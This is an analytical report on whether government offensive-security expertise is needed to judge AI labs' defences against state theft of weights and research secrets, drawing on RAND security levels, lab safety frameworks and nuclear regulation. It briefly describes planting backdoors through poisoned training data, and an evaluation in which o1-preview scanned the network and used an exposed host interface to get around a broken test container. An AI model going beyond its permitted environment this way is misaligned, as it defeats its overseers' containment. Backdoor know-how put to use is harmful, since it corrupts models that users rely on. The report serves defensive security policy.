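# Whether government offensive-security expertise is needed to judge if AI labs are secure enough

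## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable AI models. They hold files and research knowledge that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal, and they say their security is adequate. Some analysts reply that hardly anyone outside government can judge whether it is. They argue that the attackers to worry about are states, which use methods that the public literature does not describe. On this view, only people who have carried out such attacks for a government can tell whether a defence would hold.

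The argument reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that protecting the most advanced AI from a determined state would be "only possible with government help", because private companies lack expertise on state attacks. Among other measures, he wanted the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, to run continuous penetration tests, which are authorised searches for exploitable weaknesses. He said he was not a specialist. In April 2025, Harris and Harris (2025) of the firm Gladstone AI made the argument more bluntly in *America's Superintelligence Project*, after spending a year interviewing specialists.

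In this report, a lab's security is adequate if it keeps the chance of a successful attack by a named adversary below a stated level. The adversary must be named because a lab may be adequately secure against a criminal gang but highly vulnerable to China's Ministry of State Security. The expertise needed to judge the lab's security may also differ between the two cases.

### What a lab has to protect

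The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored on disk as one very large file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the source of most of the field's vocabulary. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model costs very little by comparison. The thief needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

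A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights, because it has no way to recall the thief's copy, switch it off or see what it does. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the same problem with weights that developers publish deliberately. Users can run these models on their own or rented machines, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, and pointed to press accounts of leaks at Meta and Mistral. A lab therefore cannot learn from its first serious failure the way a bank can, so someone has to judge its defences before an attack.

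Labs also have research secrets, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls these insights. It notes that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. An insight can be recorded in code or a slide deck, or simply remembered, and people can reveal it in conversation. Lab researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual ideas could make training ten times more efficient and take ten minutes to explain to another expert. Stolen weights work at once, whereas a stolen insight is of limited use to a thief without chips and engineers. But the insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, at least until rivals discover the same technique.

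The third thing to protect is the integrity of training, meaning that nobody has secretly altered the model or the data it learns from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. The least sophisticated kind of subversion is a systematic political bias. A backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger phrase, is a step more sophisticated. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Some of these attacks need no break-in, because labs train on public web pages and code. All of them leave the weights in place, so a test of whether intruders could steal the weights does not show whether they could have tampered with them.

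### Testing a lab and testing a model

Security testing in AI can mean two different activities. In the first, testers attack a lab's networks, staff and buildings. Such a group is a red team if it is authorised to pursue an attacker's goal against the organisation, usually without the defenders' knowledge. It then reports how far it got towards that goal. In the second, evaluators give a model hacking tasks and report how well it performs as an attacker. Most government testing reported in 2026 is of the second kind. A model that scores high is more worth stealing, but its score is no evidence either way about whether a thief could steal it.

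A test of a model's hacking ability can accidentally reveal a flaw in the lab's own systems. Harris and Harris describe a test in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model, had to recover a piece of text from a software container, a sealed-off environment for running programs. A bug kept the container from starting. The model scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left exposed on the host machine, and used it to start a new container that printed the text. OpenAI had found a hole in its test set-up, but it had not examined how it guards its model weights.

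### RAND's scales of attack and defence

Most writers on the subject classify attackers by the five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, that RAND drew up in consultation with experts. RAND defines each by an operation's staff, time and money, and by what the attackers have at the start.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
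| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | About 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
| OC4, standard operations of leading state services | About 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications |
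| OC5, top-priority operations of the most capable states | About 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, with the same legal cover and interception |

The classes categorize operations, and one intelligence service can mount operations of different classes. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most. Each class's budget covers one operation and excludes what the state has already spent on tools it reuses, so attacking one more target can cost far less than developing the attack from nothing.

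The step from OC3 to OC4 is the one that matters for government expertise. A private group could hire, buy or write everything listed up to OC3. OC4 adds two resources that a private group cannot lawfully have, legal cover and the interception of communications. The distinction is less clear in practice. Intelligence officials told Harris and Harris that states often train or back criminal and terrorist groups, which can then use methods that most analysts attribute only to states.

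For defenders, RAND set five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand attackers at the operational capacity (OC) level of the same number. The wording is less confident towards the top. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" syndicates or insiders, one at SL4 can likely thwart most standard state operations, and one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its experts broadly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

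RAND wrote these levels for the theft of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a parallel set of levels for insights and note that a lab might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Saying "this lab is at SL4" is therefore incomplete unless the asset is specified. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent set of levels for integrity.

### What government expertise consists of

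"Government offensive-security expertise" is shorthand for people, tools, intelligence and legal authority. It helps to consider these separately, because some carry over more than others when a state operator (someone who breaks into systems for a government) leaves for a private job.

People keep their offensive-security skill when they leave government. It includes knowing which weaknesses are worth trying, how to combine several small ones into a way in, and what a defender is likely to have overlooked. In November 2024, Harris and Harris toured a data centre with former members of elite special forces units and intelligence professionals. They write that on such tours, operators want to know who manufactures the fire alarms and which construction company put up the building. Asking those questions doesn't require a current government post, but the skill becomes outdated as systems and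 methods change.

Operators who leave government cannot take its tools with them. These tools include stocks of zero-days (software vulnerabilities that the vendor and defenders do not yet know about), devices for planting in hardware, and the servers from which an operation runs. RAND expects a capable attacker to hold several unreported vulnerabilities in widely used software at any one time. A former operator can look for new ones, but on a new employer's time and budget.

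Threat intelligence is information about what particular adversaries want, can do and are doing. A former operator takes only a little of it with her when she leaves government. She isn't allowed to repeat most of what she remembers, and she receives no more unless an agency chooses to keep briefing her. But the government can also give threat intelligence to a lab without anyone changing jobs. Harris and Harris complain that the labs receive no regular threat intelligence from the government, and they recommend routine updates and a way to declassify useful material quickly.

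Legal authority stays with the government. For an attacker, it means the legal cover and interception in RAND's definition of OC4. A private tester needs the client's permission, and the client can permit testing only of what it controls. States also have legal powers that help with defense. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* lists the authority to subject employees to intense vetting and to threaten prison for leaking secrets.

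A lab that hires a former NSA operator therefore gains a skilled person with some ageing knowledge, but not the NSA's zero-days, current reporting or powers. "We employ people who used to do this for the government" may be a true and relevant answer to a critic who doubts the lab's skill, but it doesn't address concerns about the lab's access to intelligence.

### The claim in three strengths

The strong form of the claim is that only state agencies can find the weaknesses that matter. Harris and Harris write that the most significant vulnerabilities of AI infrastructure to state-level attack "can only be identified and mitigated by intelligence, defense, and national security agencies". Their reasons are that these agencies have access to sensitive data, know the field deeply, and have experience carrying out and countering such operations. The sentence is about data centres and other infrastructure,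 and it follows a complaint that earlier work had concentrated on theft and neglected attacks meant to destroy, such as drone strikes and physical sabotage. Applying it to every weakness in a lab's network therefore stretches the claim beyond its context.

The evidence is testimony from interviews with over 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, former state hackers, and researchers and executives at the labs. Many are identified only by descriptions such as "a former intelligence official", and long passages of the published text are blacked out, with the length of the gaps randomised. The most striking case comes from the data-centre visit, where one operator judged that an attacker could destroy a key component for under $20,000. The site's own head of security guessed that recovery would take six months to a year, at a facility worth about $2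 billion. The component and the method are withheld at the sources' request, which is responsible but means that readers cannot check the finding.

Even taken at face value, much of this evidence fits a weaker claim better. The people credited with spotting the danger at the data centre were former operators who had already left government. Some of the most serious weaknesses in the report were found without any government agency's involvement. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws at the company. One gave users access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee remove weights undetected. Red teamers had found the second flaw, and it was in the company's internal records. He said both went unrepaired for months. This is one man's recollection, but if he is right, the lab knew about its weaknesses and had not acted on them.

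The remaining support for the strong claim comes from methods that states keep secret. Electronic equipment leaks electromagnetic, acoustic and other signals, and a spy can reconstruct information from them. The usual view is that these signals carry too little data for anyone to steal a whole set of weights, but Harris and Harris think it plausible that some states can do so under certain conditions. Most of their reasons are blacked out. If they are right, a tester without access to secret material would not know to test for this. The strong claim therefore rests most heavily on evidence that outsiders cannot examine. This does not make the claim false, but it limits how confident outsiders can be in it.

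The middle form is that both state expertise and private testers are necessary. Despite their "only", Harris and Harris recommend this in practice. They say the NSA should work directly with every frontier lab "alongside private sector red teams", ideally with help from security firms that have protected sensitive national sites. Banerjee and Aarne divide the work by skill, with teams from the intelligence community testing the labs' infrastructure and private companies that specialise in machine-learning security trying to poison the models. Neither group could do the whole job, since an intelligence service can be good at breaking into networks without knowing much about corrupting training data.

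The weak form of the claim is that state expertise is useful, but a lab could replace it with good private testers, published research or AI systems. *Situational Awareness* gives this some support for lower-level threats. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably resist ordinary economic espionage, and he cited trading firms that keep their edge even though an employee could reveal it in an hour's conversation.

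Different evidence would count against each form of the claim. The strong claim becomes doubtful if private testers find, without help, the weaknesses that a state service would have used. Overturning the middle claim would require them to do this reliably, and for unpublished methods too. The weak claim fails if even one component, most likely intelligence or legal authority, proves necessary and has no substitute.

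### Building security and assessing it

"Identified and mitigated" covers two jobs. Mitigation is part of building security, through measures such as designing isolated networks, shielding rooms, vetting staff and buying hardware from trustworthy suppliers. Identification is part of assessing whether those measures would stop the named attacker. In a study of how other high-risk industries enforce security standards, RAND lists security requirements and the verification of compliance as separate elements of a working regime. The arguments for government help often concern building security. Among the measures Aschenbrenner sets out, the isolated data centres, security clearances and secure rooms for researchers all serve that purpose, and the NSA's penetration tests are nearly the only form of assessment.

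On assessing security, RAND's 2024 report says that at SL4 a lab's security team must have specific experience of dealing with state attackers, and that this heavily influences how the lab runs its security assessments and red-teaming. It does not say that the experience has to come from a serving official. On building security, it says that fully reaching SL5 will likely require help from the national security community. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* gives an idea of what such a project involves, such as purpose-built facilities, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and mathematically verified protocols between the parts.

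Evidence that a lab needs the government's help to build a secure facility does not show that it needs the government's help to assess one. An ordinary auditor can see that a data centre has an internet connection where SL5 requires an isolated network. Judging whether a facility with every listed feature would keep out an OC5 operation takes much rarer knowledge. The two jobs also overlap in time, because some protections, such as shielding against leaked signals, have to be in the plans from the start. This is why Harris and Harris want intelligence agencies involved at the design stage as well as in later tests. An assessor who arrives after construction may find a fault too late for the lab to correct it.

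## Choosing the attacker a lab must withstand

Assessing a lab's security starts with deciding which attackers it should withstand. If the assessment can leave out states, the assessor has little need for experience of state hacking. Labs currently make this choice mostly by themselves, in their published safety frameworks.

### The attackers named in current frameworks

Anthropic bases its choice of attacker on what a model can do. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a model that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons calls for protection against individuals and small teams, including precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights. A model that could replace the rare specialists who design new weapons of this kind calls for protection against well-resourced groups. Anthropic puts the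 security needed for that at roughly RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most standard state operations. It suggests the same level for a model that could automate AI research, where the attackers it names are teams "backed by top-tier states" and malicious insiders up to the company's own chief executive.

These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. In its own, more modest plan, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 protections for both kinds of weapons risk. For automated research, it promises ambitious security projects aimed at defending against the world's best-resourced attackers, but no particular level of security.

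The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) did not cover attacks by state programmes that specifically target the company, sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a state. Anthropic said it excluded insiders because it was trying to prevent large numbers of people from using a model without its safeguards. It thought a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. But a thief could publish the weights, which would give everyone a model without safeguards. The argument also doesn't address theft by a rival state that wants the model for its own research.

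A lab may have some defences against an attacker that its standard leaves out. For ASL-3, Anthropic (2026) plans sweeps for hidden surveillance devices, fake model weights to lure intruders, and staff skilled in defending against advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for well-resourced intruders who stay hidden for long periods. In late 2026 the company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur writes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the clusters are meant to make theft harder for hackers, but an assessor cannot tell from this which hackers they are meant to stop.

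When a lab's plans mention states, the concern may not be theft. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic hopes that automated testing will keep it ahead of state-sponsored attackers who attempt jailbreaks.

OpenAI is less specific than Anthropic about the attacker. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model triggers security controls when it reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the AI Lab Watch newsletter, describes the appendix on those controls as mostly principles and themes. One theme, "Comprehensive Security Threat Models", amounts to a promise to think about attackers. It doesn't match each level of capability to a class of attacker, whereas Anthropic's recommendations do.

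In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its legal duties and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was rewriting that framework, after a model called Astra came close to its critical threshold for hacking. The threshold concerns what Astra could do to other people's systems, not which attackers OpenAI expects its own systems to withstand.

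Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks. That level is not meant to withstand states or even organised criminals. The framework recommends SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that could automate it.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, leaves the choice to the developer but sets a minimum. Companies that sign must say which attackers their security is meant to stop. They must include insiders, outside attackers who are not states, and any others they expect. This means they have to include states only if they expect states to attack them.

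So a lab can meet its published standard and still be vulnerable to theft by a foreign intelligence service. An assessor who reports only that a lab "meets its framework" may not be telling readers whether it could withstand the attacker they fear most.

### How RAND built its scale

RAND's levels, which two of these companies use, rest on structured expert opinion, most of it from outside government. RAND interviewed 32 people for its 2024 report. Six were government national-security staff specialising in information security, and six were prominent security experts from industry. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them in senior security jobs. The rest were four independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies and two specialists in insider threats.

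RAND used the interviews and published literature to compile 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. They range from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the site. RAND included a method if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely. It also included a few advanced methods without public evidence because several experts said states had used them, so the public scale already relies partly on secret knowledge.

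RAND then asked the experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker. It showed them draft scores, collected their objections, and then held workshops to debate the results. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the published scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average.

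Each score estimates how likely a single operation, run by the most capable actor in its class, is to carry out the attack against an average technology company with basic protection. The attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. A score of 5 for a state therefore does not mean that the state would probably steal the weights from a well-defended lab.

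RAND used the scores to help set the security levels. It generally placed each defensive measure at the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 on the attack the measure defends against. It also relied on expert judgement about how measures work together and how many layers of defence a lab needs in case some fail.

RAND disregarded a proposed score if existing evidence directly contradicted it. A single known case can refute an expert who calls an attack infeasible, but hardly any public fact can refute an expert who says a state has a secret way to carry it out. The scores for the most capable states therefore depend more on trust in the experts than the scores for criminals do.

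### What the experts disagreed about

As with the security levels, the experts agreed more about the weaker attackers (OC1 to OC3) than about state operations (OC4 and OC5). Their opinions varied little on ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing credentials, but far more on physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, recruited insiders and unusual routes to data, methods that academics seldom study or few attackers use.

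Opinions varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, which recover information from the signals that equipment leaks, and on access to a standing supply of zero-days.

The experts may have disagreed because some knew secret facts that others did not, or because they were all guessing. RAND did not publish the scores by professional background, so we can't tell from its 2024 results which explanation is right.

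For a later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, about 44 ways of stealing research insights. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth their cost, but experts from the intelligence community mostly thought these measures essential against states.

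This is direct evidence that government experience changes how an assessor sees the threat, but it does not show who is right. Former intelligence officers may have seen attacks that their colleagues have not, or they may simply be used to buildings where shielded rooms are routine.

In its 2024 scores, RAND rated eight of the 38 attack methods as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5, which gives a rough idea of how many only states can use. A lab that plans only for criminals can leave out defences against those eight, and a tester who has only imitated criminals may never think to try them. RAND adds that even some senior security experts don't know about certain tools, especially those of well-resourced states, or assume they are infeasible.

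The count of eight probably understates what states can do differently. It covers only methods the experts knew about and were willing to discuss, and RAND assumes others exist. A state may also carry out a common attack with more skill, or combine several in ways a gang could not.

But states do not need exotic methods when simple ones work. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and careless former employees. These attacks succeed mainly because the defender made a mistake. An assessment against a state attacker has to cover more, but it still has to cover every weakness an amateur could exploit.

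### Why public incidents undercount state attacks

Counting publicly known attacks is a poor substitute for expert opinion, because the count misses most of what states do. Many of the national-security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by advanced attackers also continue for years before anyone discovers them.

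The public learns that a state carried out an attack only if someone notices the attack, traces it to that state and decides to publish. Spies benefit from staying hidden, unlike criminals who must reveal themselves to collect a ransom, and a victim who catches spies may have commercial or diplomatic reasons to say nothing.

Suppose the public record contained ten state thefts from technology companies. If half of all such thefts came to light, there would have been 20 in total, but if only one in fifty did, there would have been 500. We can't tell from the record which figure is closer, and another decade of public reports wouldn't help unless someone also learned what share of thefts go unreported.

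The missing cases probably also differ from the known ones, because careless operations are easier to catch. A lab that learns only from published incidents therefore prepares for attackers who failed to stay hidden. RAND gives many examples of states inventing new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them.

Leaks occasionally give some indication of how often states attack. RAND cites a *Washington Post* report, based on secret documents, that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. The figure supports the view that leading states attack often, but it does not show how many of the operations succeeded or how many targeted companies.

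Government agencies have a fuller record than the public does because they know about their own operations, the foreign ones they have detected, and those their allies report to them. But the classified record also omits foreign operations that no one has detected.

### Why the price of an exploit is a poor guide

Some analysts estimate a system's security by the cost of breaking into it. They might say that an exploit (a working means of using a vulnerability) for Google's Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, so an attacker would need at least that much. This is reasonable for a gang that has to buy the exploit for one job, but not for a state that already owns it and can reuse it.

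For that state, the cost of attacking one more target is roughly

*m + pV*

where *m* is the cost of running the attack, *p* is the chance that the attack exposes the exploit so that the vendor fixes it, and *V* is what the exploit is still worth for later operations. If running the attack costs $5,000, the chance of exposure is 2 per cent and the exploit is worth $500,000, one more attack costs about $15,000. These figures are invented, except that $500,000 is RAND's illustration of a price. They show how a lab could believe that an attack costs half a million dollars when it costs the state a small fraction of that.

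If better monitoring raised the chance of exposure to 50 per cent, the formula would put the cost of the same attack at $255,000. Even if the monitoring could not stop the attack, it would make a state more reluctant to use a valuable exploit against the lab. Estimating the chance of exposure requires some idea of how the attacker operates and how much it minds being caught. Former state operators may be able to help, since they have had to decide whether to risk exploits themselves.

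### Does the government have to set the threat?

Public data undercount state attacks, market prices overstate what such attacks cost, and only intelligence agencies have the missing information. The argument for letting the government choose the attacker a lab must withstand is based on these gaps. But the agencies could supply the information and let someone else choose.

Intelligence agencies can help with only part of the decision. They can estimate what China's services can do and whether those services are trying to steal model weights. They have no special knowledge of how much risk of theft the public should accept, or how much slower AI research should become to reduce it. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the benefits and drawbacks of measures that would hurt productivity. Classified reports might settle some of the dispute about benefits, but someone would still have to judge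 what those benefits are worth.

Agencies can also be wrong, and outsiders have trouble finding out. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies reported that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the major judgements in the agencies' key estimate overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Readers without clearances could not check this beforehand.

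The incentives around a lab could lead to similar mistakes. An agency that understates a threat gets blamed if a theft follows, while the lab bears most of the cost of unnecessary precautions. The agency might also gain money or influence from a larger role in AI. These incentives justify examining its estimates closely, but they don't show that any particular estimate is inflated.

An agency may also have reasons to understate the threat. If it warns labs about a secret method, it may reveal that it uses that method, and it is unlikely to list itself among the attackers. RAND mostly assumes that the attacker is a foreign state, but it warns that companies will find security much harder in countries whose own intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. If the government of such a country chose which attackers its labs must withstand, it could leave out the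 one with the easiest access, its own intelligence services.

The case for government input is therefore stronger than the case for government control. An assessor who has to consider OC4 or OC5 attackers should want classified information about them, but the public should also want someone outside the agency to see the same information and check the agency's interpretation. American nuclear regulation shows how this can work.

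### The nuclear industry's named attacker

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, tells plant owners which attacker they must be able to defeat, called the design basis threat. NRC staff study classified intelligence from other agencies and recommend changes to it, and the commissioners decide whether to adopt them. The published rule describes dedicated attackers with military training who are willing to die. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider, and since 2007 the rule has also covered cyberattacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

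The NRC then tests the guards in force-on-force exercises. A mock attacking team tries to reach a set of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core, while the plant's guards try to stop it. Both sides use weapons adapted to fire lasers, and inspectors judge whether the attackers would have destroyed the equipment. In 2005 Congress required an exercise at each plant at least once every three years, compared with about once every eight years under an earlier programme.

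Between 1991 and 2001, the exercises exposed significant weaknesses at close to half the plants tested. In later reports to Congress, the NRC has recorded such weaknesses in only a small minority of exercises. Better security probably explains part of the change, but outsiders cannot tell how much because the NRC keeps the details secret.

In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the exercises. It found that plants had brought in extra guards for them, and that the mock attackers lacked training in terrorist tactics and used unrealistic weapons. The following year the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the attackers. Wackenhut also guarded nearly half of the country's plants, so in some exercises it would be testing its own staff.

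Another GAO report, in 2006, examined how the NRC had chosen the attacker that nuclear plants must withstand. The NRC's threat specialists had drafted a list of weapons that plants should be ready to face, then removed some after the industry objected. GAO said this created the appearance that the NRC had considered what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, when it should have considered only the threat.

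The NRC had classified intelligence, and cost still seems to have influenced its decision, which suggests that intelligence alone doesn't determine which attacker a regulator chooses. The public learned of the problem because GAO had auditors with security clearances, who could read the secret material and publish a general account of what they found. A similar body could check an intelligence agency's decision about which attackers AI labs must withstand.

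### Where the comparison with a lab fails

The largest difference is that nuclear plants do not have to withstand attacks by states, the attackers that matter most to a lab. Since 1967, federal rules have excused owners from designing plants to resist attack by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The government takes responsibility for those attacks, and a foreign state that attacked a reactor would risk war. A state that copied a lab's weights would be committing espionage, which governments constantly do to each other and seldom answer with force.

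An armed assault on a plant is obvious and may be over within minutes, so a team can rehearse it in full. An OC4 operation can run for a year, much of the time without the victim noticing, and an exercise of a few days can't reproduce that. A plant's guards also know which equipment to protect and where it is, whereas some of a lab's most valuable secrets are in its researchers' heads.

A description of the attacker also goes out of date much faster in computing than in physical security. Guns and explosives change slowly, so the NRC can keep the same basic description for years. A new method of attack or a change in a lab's network can alter what a state can do to the lab within weeks. Whoever defines the threat for a lab would need to revise it often, using current intelligence.

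## Reviewing a lab's defences against a standard

Once someone has named the attacker, an assessor can learn a lot about a lab without attacking anything. She compares the lab's records and systems with a written list of defences, which security professionals call controls. Several of the lists written for AI labs adapt Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Under NIST's companion guide, assessors can examine records, interview people, or test a mechanism, for instance by trying a door that should be locked.

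### Finding every copy of the weights

The review starts by mapping where the model weights are, which people and programs can reach them, and which controls restrict that access. A lab usually has more than one copy, because it saves versions during training, loads the finished model onto servers in several data centres, and gives copies to the teams that test it. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists extra copies with weaker protection, incorrect settings and less secure ways of logging in among the ways to bypass a lab's main security system.

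The map also has to include suppliers. Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter. They broke into some of the less secure companies on the project and used that access to reach others.

An assessor can never complete the same map for research secrets, because even after checking who has access to the code, she can't inspect what researchers remember.

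### Checking one control

One of RAND's controls for model weights is to "Encrypt model weights and restrict access to authorized personnel only." An assessor can't check this as written, because it doesn't specify who is authorised. NIST's catalogue leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in. A related control, reproduced in FedRAMP's *rev5 control guidance* (FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services), requires an organisation to authorise access for whichever individuals and roles it defines. A lab could name twelve engineers or its whole research staff. The assessor has to judge that choice before she checks whether the lab follows it.

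Suppose the lab allows only twelve named engineers to use the weights and requires a second person to approve each use. The storage system can produce a list of every account able to read the files, which is better evidence than the policy document because the document shows only what the rules are. The list will probably have more than twelve entries, because training programs and backup software have accounts too, and administrators may be able to give themselves access. The assessor then checks a sample of recorded reads for matching approvals. She also asks someone outside the group to try opening a file, and one of the twelve to try without a second person's approval.

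The control could pass all these checks and still fail to protect the weights. If a team copied the weights to a faster cluster for an experiment, and everyone on the project can read the new folder, the limit protects only the original, whose access records would still look perfect. The assessor would find the problem only by searching for other copies, which takes persistence and good knowledge of how AI labs work, but no experience of state hacking.

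### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding public list of requirements. It is a preliminary draft, dated March and released in May, of what a lab would need to meet SL5, RAND's highest security level. Its writers belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. They want labs to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

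About 100 people take part in the task force's technical work, including security engineers from the labs and government security specialists. The acknowledgements name the head of security at OpenAI, the deputy head of security at Anthropic, and Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the NSA. A lab that follows the draft therefore benefits somewhat from government experience without hiring anyone who has it. But the draft does not show which requirements came from that experience, so readers can't tell how much it contributed.

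The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, so it keeps NIST's wording for each control and adds guidance or fills in blanks. It has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply-chain risk. The web edition that the SL5 Task Force (2026) updated on 4 June also has 43. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), published in August, has 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. The SL5 list is shorter only because the draft is incomplete, and a lab could have all 43 controls and still be far from SL5. The draft covers measures that take years to prepare and leaves most ordinary controls to existing rules for classified systems, which the task force plans to map in later versions.

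Most of the 43 concern facilities, hardware and staff. The lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay inside that network in "weight enclaves", isolated zones that run only tested and cryptographically signed code. The buildings would follow the US intelligence agencies' construction rules for rooms that hold secret material. AI chips would have to protect their memory even from the computer they are plugged into, and chip companies must design such features before manufacturing begins.

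One control limits the damage if an intruder gets past everything else. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave. The time needed to send out a stolen model is

*T = 8S / R*

where *S* is the model's size in bytes and *R* is the cap in bits per second. With a model of one terabyte and a cap of one megabit per second, *T* is 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Both figures are invented, since Thiergart and colleagues leave the right cap as an open question. An assessor could measure the actual rate in an afternoon. Whether 93 days is long enough is a harder question, because RAND's standard state operation (OC4) lasts a year. A cap of 100 kilobits per second would stretch the theft to about two and a half years, but would also slow legitimate work. The method does nothing for a research secret that fits in 10 kilobytes, which would get through even the slower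 connection in under a second.

### Where the draft relies on the government

Thiergart and colleagues write that some of their requirements "approximate government security capabilities where private-sector approaches may be insufficient". Four of the requirements include a warning like this.

| Requirement | What a private lab can do | What the government can add |
|---|---|---|
| Staff vetting | Use a disclosure form modelled on the government's SF-86, check lawful private sources and, for sensitive jobs, interview the applicant and referees | Information sharing, classified contracts or new legal powers |
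| Encryption between sites | Connect two devices from different suppliers in series, each validated to a public federal standard (FIPS 140-3, Level 3) | NSA "Type 1" devices, which meet a higher standard and are available only to the government and its contractors |
| Genuine chips | Buy from approved lists of bidders and manufacturers | The Trusted Foundry programme, closed to companies without government contracts |
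| Approval of secure facilities | Have the lab's own security chief or site manager certify them | Accreditation by a government body |

A lab could not fill any of these gaps just by hiring a former state hacker. Three of the four mainly concern creating security measures, and only facility approval is directly about assessing them. On facility approval, the paper questions whether a lab's certification of its own rooms provides any meaningful assurance.

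Copying the government's vetting methods can also create new risks. The SF-86, the US government's form for security clearance applicants, asks about debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Ladish recounts how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including answers to this form. If a lab collects similar answers, a foreign intelligence service could steal them and use them to blackmail staff, so the assessor needs to check how the lab protects those answers as well as the weights.

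The draft leaves some important choices to the lab. NIST's control on data theft requires tests of whether data can get out, at intervals the organisation chooses. Thiergart and colleagues keep that requirement but don't set an interval or specify who should do the testing.

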